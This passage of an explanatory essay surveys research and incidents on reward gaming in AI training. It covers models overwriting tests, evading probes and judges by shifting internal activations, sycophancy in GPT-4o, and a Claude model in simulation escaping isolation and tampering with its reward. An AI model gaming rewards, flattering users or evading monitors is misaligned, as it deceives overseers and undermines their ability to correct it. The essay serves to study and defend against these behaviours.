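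| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The comparison between the 90 percent detector and the real ones is a little uneven, because the 90 percent detector also catches much more gaming. The 70 percent detector is better evidence. On these figures, gaming has a larger average reward advantage under it than under either real detector, yet it did at least as well as they did. The averages can't explain that result, but the lack of a pattern in the detector's errors could.

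Nobody can use a detector like this in practice, because building one requires the true label for every answer. Adding random noise to a real judge would not help, because the judge's systematic errors would remain. Developers can, however, test whether a detector's errors follow a pattern, and Wong and colleagues recommend evaluating detectors on this as well as on accuracy.

### Accuracy before and after training

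A probe can fail either because the model writes gamed answers of a kind the probe already misses, or because the model's internal activations change so that the probe no longer detects answers it would have caught. To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues ran the probe on the same answers twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. Since the text is identical, any difference in score must come from a change inside the model.

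In the runs with a probe penalty, the model first exploited the probe's existing errors. The model's activations changed only later, when gaming was already common. By the end, this change had lowered the probe's score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier work had suggested that an ordinary penalty wouldn't cause this kind of change, so the result is evidence that probes aren't safe to use in this way.

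The judge also did badly, with its accuracy falling by 43 percent in three of the runs. Wong and colleagues then gave the same answers to three other judges that were not used in the training, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30 to 34 percent. A second judge is therefore a weak check on the first, at least when both are language models of roughly this kind.

Some judges worked better than others once models were trained against them, and their accuracy before training did not predict which ones would. GLM 5.1 and the Qwen judge started with nearly equal accuracy, about 85 and 86 percent. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for models trained against the Qwen judge. Letting the judges reason before they answered helped the Qwen judge but made GLM 5.1 worse.

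In the most worrying case, the detector got worse during a run in which the model never took up gaming. Wong and colleagues set a probe to flag so readily that it flagged about 60 percent of answers at the start. These flags were all false alarms, and they had almost disappeared by the end of training because the model's activations had changed in a way that avoided them. On a separate set of gamed answers, the probe then caught 48 percent, down from 89 percent before the run. This is only one run, but developers who saw no gaming and almost no flags would probably have concluded that the detector was working, and they might have kept relying on it.

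### How hard to press

A heavier penalty strengthens the incentive both to stop gaming and to evade the detector. Wong and colleagues measured how large the penalties were relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps, before gaming appeared. Runs with larger relative penalties gamed less often (correlation −0.65). Among runs that used probes, those with larger relative penalties also showed somewhat more internal change, but this correlation was much weaker (magnitude 0.24).

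A model may give up on the task when avoiding flags is worth more than doing it. When the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct program, in 40 percent of runs the model stopped trying to solve the problems and produced worthless answers that the probe didn't flag. This was rare overall, happening in 12 of 670 runs.

Developers can also use screening, which drops flagged answers from training so that the model is neither rewarded nor penalised for them. Screening with a probe completely prevented the change in activations, but it didn't prevent gaming, because answers the probe already missed still earned their full reward. Screening with judges had no advantage over a penalty.

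### Correct labels used only as a filter

Screening can fail even when the labels are perfect. When Wong and colleagues removed every answer that truly gamed the reward, the model still learned to game it in four out of ten runs.

The cause was the definition of gaming, which counted an answer only if it overwrote the tests and its program was also wrong. Answers therefore stayed in the training data if they overwrote the tests but included a correct program, or if they tried to overwrite the tests but failed the model's own version of them. Training on these answers could make overwriting tests more common, and once it was common, the model was gaming whenever its program was wrong.

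These labels were right about outcomes, which the intended objective concerned, but they didn't cover conduct. In training, the choice to define gaming by outcomes or by conduct can decide whether the gaming comes back. The same question arose with the Gemini agent that edited the test script before submitting a correct program, though there it looked like a dispute over words.

In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a detector's performance also depends on whether its training labels mark every attempted shortcut or only those that fooled the tests. They trained detectors on coding trajectories labelled each way. On tasks with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful attempts had an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65 at identifying attempts, so some tended to rank attempts as less suspicious than honest work. Detectors trained on all attempts had an AUC of at least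 0.96.

Penalties seem to work better than filters when the definition of gaming is narrow. *Steering RL Training*, which the same researchers published in December 2025 as a smaller version of the study, compared the two methods using perfect labels. The model gamed almost none of its answers after training with the penalty. With the filter it gamed 0.9 percent, and the rate rose slowly during training. The researchers suggest that a penalty also discourages behaviour that usually accompanies gaming, and a filter does not. The comparison had only three runs with each method.

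*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a different way for correct labels to fail. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the test cases was wrong, so that a program could pass only by treating that case specially. The experiment went as follows:

1. They added an instruction that encouraged the model to pass the tests by any means, and it gamed 28 percent of its answers.
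2. They kept only honest answers and checked them by hand, which left 146.
3. They trained the model to reproduce these answers, but with the encouraging instruction removed from the prompt.
4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The model gamed more often after training than before, even though it had trained only on honest solutions. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, the rate of gaming fell, as one would expect.

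Their explanation is that although the answers were honest, about half of the reasoning before them mentioned the test cases, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. The model learned to think about the tests this way even when nobody had asked it to, which sometimes led to gaming.

This result should be read cautiously. The researchers produced the effect by changing the prompt, and they say this is almost certainly not why leading models game their rewards today. The model also learned by copying examples rather than by earning rewards. The obvious control, suggested in comments on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, would be to train on the answers without the reasoning, and one of the researchers agreed that this would be very informative. The same training increased gaming in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, because those two had started at high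 rates. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more gaming than keeping it.

The two experiments fail for different reasons, but in both the labels were correct and the developers used them only to choose what to keep. A verdict on the final answer doesn't cover everything the model learns from that answer. For an account of value to be enough on its own, it would have to cover the attempts and the reasoning too, or the developers would have to use it to discourage bad behaviour rather than just leave that behaviour out.

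### When training against a detector works

Some detectors have kept working after a system was trained against them. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and penalised it using a detector that read the activations the model computed while writing its code. The share of test-passing solutions that were gamed was 82 to 91 percent without the penalty and 1 to 5 percent with a strong one. The detector remained accurate as the model changed, and the model still wrote correct programs without gaming the tests.

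This seems to contradict the results of Wong and colleagues, whose probe failed. The results probably differ because the probes were trained on different data. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on about 133,000 trajectories from the same model on the same kind of problem, with labels that covered attempts as well as successes. The probe that failed was trained on other kinds of deception.

Wong and colleagues' results support this reading. They trained a second probe on gamed answers from three earlier runs in the coding setting. When they repeated those three runs with this probe as a penalty, the model never started gaming and its activations did not change. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed gaming, but the activations changed even more than they had with the first probe. So a narrow probe can work very well, but it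 may be less accurate outside the conditions it was made for. *Steering RL Training* also reported success with a probe, which in three runs beat a detector that was 90 percent accurate and made random errors. That probe, too, was trained on gamed answers to the same kind of problem.

Cundy and Gleave looked at a related problem, whether training with a lie detector makes a chatbot honest. In their experiments a lie that the detector missed was worth 2 points, the truth was worth 1, and a lie that it caught cost 1. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies at random, lying earns

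$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t$$

on average, which is less than the truth earns as soon as $t$ is above one third. Training did not always respect this sum. In the worst cases, the models lied in more than 85 percent of their answers and evaded the detector.

For a model to become honest, the detector had to catch enough of its lies. It also helped to penalize the model for moving away from an honest starting model, as the work of Laidlaw and colleagues would suggest, and to limit how much it could explore. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers instead of trying out their own lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates, presumably because they had fewer chances to find a lie that worked.

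Developers can also make honest work more rewarding. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their coding problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20 to 49 percent. Without a detector, the share of runs that gamed the reward fell from 100 to 60 percent, and gaming began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training left that share almost unchanged, so the easier problems weren't just delaying the gaming.

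This should help, judging by the sums for the 90 percent detector. At a success rate of 20 percent, trying earns an average of 0.8, the same as gaming. At 49 percent, trying earns 1.67. But easy problems don't help if they come in the wrong order. *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs on coding problems, found that going from easy problems to hard ones makes gaming worse.

Wong and colleagues finally applied what they had learned to the other two settings. They made the detectors flag more readily, chose easier problems and a stronger judge, and used the probes for screening instead of penalties. The table shows how far gaming fell compared with training without a detector.

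| Setting | Detector | Original version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probe | No reduction | 22.4 points |
| Medical | Judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | 9 points |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | 86.2 points |

On the medical task, both detectors reduced gaming to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. The judge also reduced gaming to that level for biographies, but the reference text supported only 32 percent of the claims in them, compared with 49 percent when the reward had no loophole. The probe mostly failed for biographies. It caught 68 percent of gamed answers before training, but only about 30 percent of those that appeared during training.

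These improvements relied on outside information, because the researchers set the probes' thresholds using labelled examples of gaming from the same settings. The improved medical probe also wrongly flagged 48 percent of the honest answers in its test set. That is tolerable when flagged answers are only dropped from training and the model can easily write more, but it would be much harder to accept if honest answers were scarce or hard to produce.

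### Small models and known loopholes

All of this evidence comes from easier conditions than developers of leading models face. Wong and colleagues used a single model with 4 billion parameters, which wrote no reasoning, and most of their runs lasted 400 steps or fewer. They expect larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways. Their judges were also much larger than the model being judged, and even the Qwen judge had nearly 60 times as many parameters. A company training the most capable model available has no judge with that kind of advantage.

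More importantly, the researchers knew every loophole in advance, so they could count gamed answers exactly, notice when a detector had stopped working, and collect examples for a better one. The probes that held up best had learned from many examples of the kind of gaming they were meant to prevent. Wong and colleagues list building detectors that need less of this knowledge as an open problem, and advise developers not to treat any detector as a substitute for a well-designed reward.

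## People revising the objective while training goes on

Outside experiments, developers usually learn about a loophole because a model has started to use it. They then repair it and carry on. The work runs in a loop:

1. Developers train the model for a while and keep records of what it does and how it scores.
2. A person or a monitor notices something odd, such as a sudden jump in the score or a phrase that keeps turning up.
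3. Somebody reads a sample of the records and decides whether the model is gaming the reward, doing the job in an unexpected way, or struggling with a broken test.
4. If the model is gaming the reward, developers look for whatever made the gaming pay. They change the reward or the environment, meaning the task and the files, tools and tests that come with it.
5. They resume training, either from the current model or from a copy they saved before the behaviour appeared.

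Anthropic went through this loop in February 2026 with Mythos Preview, one of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. By adding excessive disclaimers, it also kept collecting a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved copy from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

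Somebody had to decide that the disclaimers were padding, because an honest answer to a hard medical question may need several, and nobody could have told from a count alone that there were too many. Writing the new reward required another judgement, because it still had to favour the caveats that belonged there. Even resuming the run involves a judgement of value, since the developers accept whatever oddities remain.

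### Stopping the run instead of adding a penalty

The effect of a flag on training depends on what developers do with it. When Wong and colleagues penalised models for flags, the models often learned to evade the detector. If developers only stop the run and investigate when they see a flag, the model earns nothing by avoiding it. Closing the loophole then removes the reason to game the reward, and going back to an earlier saved copy removes what the model has learned since.

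Repeated repair can favour gaming that nobody notices, because people repair only what they notice. Suppose an environment has five loopholes, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being one whose use reviewers can spot, and the model will find them all if training goes on long enough. Developers close each loophole that reviewers spot, then resume training. The run ends without gaming only if reviewers can spot all five, which has a probability of $0.8^5$, or 33 percent. In the other 67 percent of cases, it ends with gaming that nobody has seen. The first loophole the model finds has only a 20 percent chance of being one that reviewers can't spot, but after each repair the model keeps training and can find another.

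This sum assumes that each repair closes one loophole, but a good repair can close many. If engineers move the tests to a machine the coding agent can't reach, they also block ways of editing the tests that nobody had thought of. Forbidding only the edit they caught would leave those other ways open.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts in a 2026 essay that people can keep up with repairs indefinitely. A model can make millions of attempts and learn something about the reward from each, while information about what people really want comes from far fewer human verdicts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue in *MONA* (2025) that repair works only if whoever supplies the reward can recognise the bad behaviour, which may stop being true as systems find strategies that people don't understand.

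### When the testers felt uneasy

Noticing something odd doesn't help if people then decide to ignore it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger.

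Before OpenAI launched the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch evaluation that measured sycophancy, although the company's written principles for its models discouraged it. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began a full withdrawal.

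Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was that OpenAI trusted automated evaluations and user trials over its testers. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong call, and has committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions even when the metrics look good. The case for this is reasonable, but it rests on one launch where the uneasy testers were right. To know how much weight their unease deserves, we would also need to know how often testers feel uneasy about harmless changes.

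The numbers and the testers' unease both came from human judgement. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings recorded what they liked as they read an answer, while the testers compared the model's behaviour with how OpenAI wanted it to behave. Adding more human feedback to a reward therefore doesn't always bring it closer to the intended objective. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also points out that no single default personality could suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

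### Where the goblins came from

In the next case, nobody could have found the fault by judging answers one at a time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent, but the rise did not seem alarming at the time.

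The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The team then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs that mentioned them.

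The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, in nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused model outputs as examples for later training, which could teach the model to imitate a tic that had been rewarded. The company withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same habit. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

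Statistics were enough to trace the goblins to a reward, but not to show that they were a fault. OpenAI admits that one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, so people had to decide how many were too many. They also had to distinguish the tic from ordinary use. The search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### When repair falls behind

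By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged problems, but a person had to judge each one, and new faults appeared faster than staff could fix them. The company also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and returned them to use only after repairing them.

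In a separate pause in the summer, Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and better isolate its test systems. Anthropic adapted the new monitor for training so that models would have no incentive to evade it. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments remained closed until someone could review them by hand.

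Anthropic's human reviewers also made mistakes. They sometimes dismissed flags on environments that were flawed, which kept those environments in training longer. A loop that stops for human judgement depends on that judgement being sound, and reviewers who see many false alarms may well become quicker to dismiss the next flag.

To see what happens without such repairs, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had gamed or that reviewers had found open to gaming. In simulations, this model broke out of its isolated environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the cybersecurity simulations. This is good evidence that a lot of unrepaired gaming can do serious harm. It is weaker evidence about how much harm Anthropic's repairs prevented, because the experiment concentrated on flawed environments,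 while ordinary training also included many sound ones. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in the summer's incidents.

### Letting users adjust the reward

The developers in these cases revised the reward from outside, every few days or months. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose continually adjusting it in response to user feedback. If a user asks an agent to improve their fitness, the agent's reward might combine measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user becomes unhappy with the results, their feedback changes which measurements the reward includes and how much each one counts. The agent can therefore learn from many measurements with only a little feedback from the user.

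Silver and Sutton think people could correct a bad reward during training, before it did much harm. For example, if an agent was making too many paperclips, its reward would change once people showed concern. They compare this with how people change the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming those goals. They acknowledge that this approach can't guarantee perfect alignment.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that if the user's feedback is the final standard, an agent can do well by being useful, but also by deceiving or manipulating the user. A more capable agent would be better at both. The paperclip example has a similar weakness. An agent rewarded for making paperclips has a reason to stop people from becoming concerned if it can predict that signs of concern will lead to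 a new reward.

Silver and Sutton's proposal is strongest where the measurements are hard to fake and the user can easily see the result, and weaker where the agent can strongly influence what the user sees or believes. The thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o is a mild example of this weakness, because flattery improved the feedback without improving the answers.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

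Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, mathematically analyse an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise that reward. In their example, a child who will become either a banker or a doctor asks one parent which career to value, and the answer determines which one the child should value. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if the parent says "banker", but becoming a doctor earns only 1 if the parent says "doctor", because being a banker is easier.

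What can go wrong depends on what the child knows about the parents.

| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | None |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Can change the answer, but not the average |
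| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Decides the answer |

If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick its own reward by choosing which parent to ask. It asks the mother and earns 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, and show that it can even lead an agent to do something worse by every standard it might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, although asking the father would have left it better off by either career's standard.

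A learning process is unriggable if the agent's behaviour can't change the reward function it will learn on average. The child's questions meet this condition if the parents answer independently with equal chances. But an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50 percent either way, but the agent can expect more reward if it swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

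The stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the agent only discovers facts its actions can't alter. Let $\mu$ be a possible world, $h$ everything the agent has done and seen, and $R$ a reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities $P(R\mid\mu)$ such that

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Each world determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's experience matters only as evidence about which world it is in. This condition holds for the parents who always agree, but not for parents who answer independently. In a world where they disagree, asking the mother would make "banker" certainly right and asking the father would do the same for "doctor", so the right reward function depends on whom the agent asks as well as on the world.

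Armstrong and colleagues also ran the example as a small simulation in which an agent can walk to a parent, some money or a stethoscope. It loses 0.1 points per move, and if it asks neither parent, its reward is an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to go straight for the money without asking. This scored 4.9 by the mixed reward but −0.1 by the correct one, by which fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

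They propose defining the reward by what people would have said if the agent had not acted. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now has a reason to write the note itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that person would have written had the agent never been turned on, it gains nothing by forging the note. In the simulation, the researchers defined the right reward as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. An agent using this definition went directly to the right career when it already knew her answer.

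But somebody has to define all this in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues think a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a serious objection to Silver and Sutton's proposal.

The objection that a model could learn to steer revisions of its reward is weaker when applied to the loop that developers of language models use. When developers change a reward after reading some trajectories, ordinary training doesn't give those trajectories credit for the rewards that later ones earn, so the model has no direct training incentive to steer the revision. An agent that learned from one long stream of experience would have that incentive, because its earlier actions could earn credit for later rewards. Even without an incentive, a model's behaviour can affect the revision by accident, for instance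 if developers are less inclined to remove a tic because they find it charming.

### Asking before anything happens

People can also give their verdicts before the agent acts, which gives the agent fewer chances to influence those verdicts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that first learns from random actions how the environment responds. The method then invents trajectories, has a user label each step good, neutral or unsafe, and trains a group of reward models on the labels. It repeats this until the user is satisfied, and an agent acts on the learned reward only after that.

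The method searches for the most informative trajectories, including those for which the reward models give different predictions and those unlike anything the user has labelled. It also searches for the trajectories with the highest predicted reward, since some of these will score well only because of a mistake in the reward models. The user can then correct the mistake before an agent exploits it. For example, an engineer might read an invented record of a coding agent overwriting its tests and label that step unsafe.

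In a simple navigation task, the learned reward recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75 percent of the time. However, the users were simulated, and real people would make more mistakes. The method also has to model the environment well enough to generate examples of the exploit. If its model doesn't include the possibility that an agent can edit the test files, it can't generate an example of that for people to judge.

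*SimHack* (2026) uses earlier training runs to forecast when gaming will take over, so that developers can choose a safer training plan. It sorts a model's answers to each problem into correct, gamed and other. It then estimates from a few runs how a reward for an answer to one problem changes the chances of each type of answer to other problems. With these estimates, it can simulate a new plan without training the model.

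After learning from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the simulator predicted the step at which at least half of all answers would be gamed under eight training plans for a model with 4 billion. Its typical error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates based on five real runs of the same plan. When the researchers used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems, gaming became dominant an average of 96.6 percent later than with four standard orderings. This comparison may slightly favor the simulator, since the standard orderings included one that put easy problems first, which tends to bring gaming on sooner.

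People could use a forecast like this to decide when to look most carefully or when to stop a run. It can't replace an independent account of value, because the researchers knew the loopholes and used held-out tests and rules to identify gamed answers. The forecasts also cover only gaming that those tests and rules can detect, so a plan that looks safe might lead to gaming that they miss.

### Approving steps without seeing outcomes

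Farquhar and colleagues try to prevent one kind of gaming without having to detect it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that come later, so a model can learn to set up a trick in one step and get rewarded for it in a later one. Under their method, MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward and an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer must not base this estimate on what happened afterwards.

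In one of their experiments, a model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. Another language model checks that the tests are correct. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. A model that has to count items in a list might test only the empty list, for instance, and then submit a program that always returns zero. These numbers, invented for illustration, show why:

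| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training reinforces trivial tests because they make the program easier to write. MONA doesn't reward that, so the slightly better score for thorough tests is enough to favor them. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward but did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

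The overseer still has to prefer the good action, at least slightly. David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, told AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan that the scoring model had instructions to check only correctness but probably also favoured more complete tests. Filan objected that if it had scored trivial tests just as highly, nothing in MONA would have discouraged them. Lindner didn't expect models to start out writing trivial tests, but the team had not tried a reward for correctness alone. MONA's overseer therefore needs some knowledge of value but doesn't need to recognise the whole trick.

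It also doesn't stop a model from gaming a single step. A model can still flatter whoever approves its actions, or write a program with a separate line for each test case. Filan raised a further objection, which he attributed to Richard Ngo, that an overseer who imagines the future wrongly may approve the first step of a bad plan. For example, somebody might approve a book's opening paragraph because they expect the book to sell well, without realising that it will turn out to be propaganda.

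Ignoring outcomes also limits what the model can learn. It won't learn an effective strategy that its overseer doesn't understand, such as the AlphaGo move that Go experts first took for a blunder, and it can't learn from a program that fails a month after approval. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they think the risks are still too small to justify these limits.

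### Appeals and random audits

Millidge would keep automatic rewards but give the model other ways to respond to a bad task, such as appealing it. His proposal is partly a response to the Hugging Face incident, where many of the tasks seemed impossible. Gaming may be the only way to score on an impossible task, and he argues that if we only punish the cheating we see, we train models to cheat more subtly. Anthropic likewise found that environments that models can game, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

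An appeal must include evidence that is easy to check, such as proof that a necessary file is missing. The model must also state the probability that its appeal will succeed. It then loses the square of the difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A model that states 90 percent loses 0.01 if the appeal succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. On average, a model loses least by stating its actual estimate, so exaggerating doesn't help it.

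After each task, a verifier checks for gaming, and the model separately confesses to any it has committed. If the two disagree, a more powerful verifier examines the case, and the hardest cases go to a person. The system also audits a random few of the cases where neither the verifier nor the model reports gaming, because otherwise a model that fooled the verifier and didn't confess would never be examined further. These audits help only if the auditors can recognise gaming when they see it.

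The scheme is an untested proposal, and Millidge accepts that it can't eliminate gaming. The verifiers might all miss the same problem, and the person at the end can be wrong, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes were. He also thinks there is sometimes no good answer to whether a model has gamed its reward, and he suggests marking those attempts unresolved and not training on them.

### Whether people have an answer to give

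Some cases may have no good answer because the people in charge haven't worked out what they want. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) that people have to infer their own values from evidence such as feelings of satisfaction or regret. Like sight, these feelings are informative but can mislead. Someone who enjoys a drug but knows that it acts directly on the brain's reward system may conclude that the pleasure is weak evidence of what they value.

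On this view, a developer who revises a reward may be working out what they want, as well as correcting a reward that expressed it badly. When OpenAI's staff first saw a goblin in a model's answer, they may have had no opinion about how often a model should mention goblins. They formed one by reading many answers. Their first reaction was evidence, but they were right not to treat it as final.

This uncertainty matters less for overwritten tests than for tasks like personal advice, where people may change their minds about what helped them.

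Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, considers in *Learning Normativity* (2020) how a system could learn if all its feedback were open to correction. He compares this with learning a language. People make mistakes when they speak, so their speech is an imperfect guide to correct usage. Grammar books can also be wrong, and so can the principles people use to judge those books. Children still learn to speak well. Demski wants a system that learns the same way, treating each piece of feedback as possibly mistaken and accepting feedback on how it interprets other feedback.

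That would suit people who are still working out what they value, but it makes the conditions of Armstrong and colleagues harder to meet. In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward, or at least its probability, depends on facts the system can't change. If people form some of their values by seeing what the system does, the system has influenced which reward is right. Developers could ask what people would have said if nobody had turned the system on, but those people would never have seen the goblins and might have no opinion about them.
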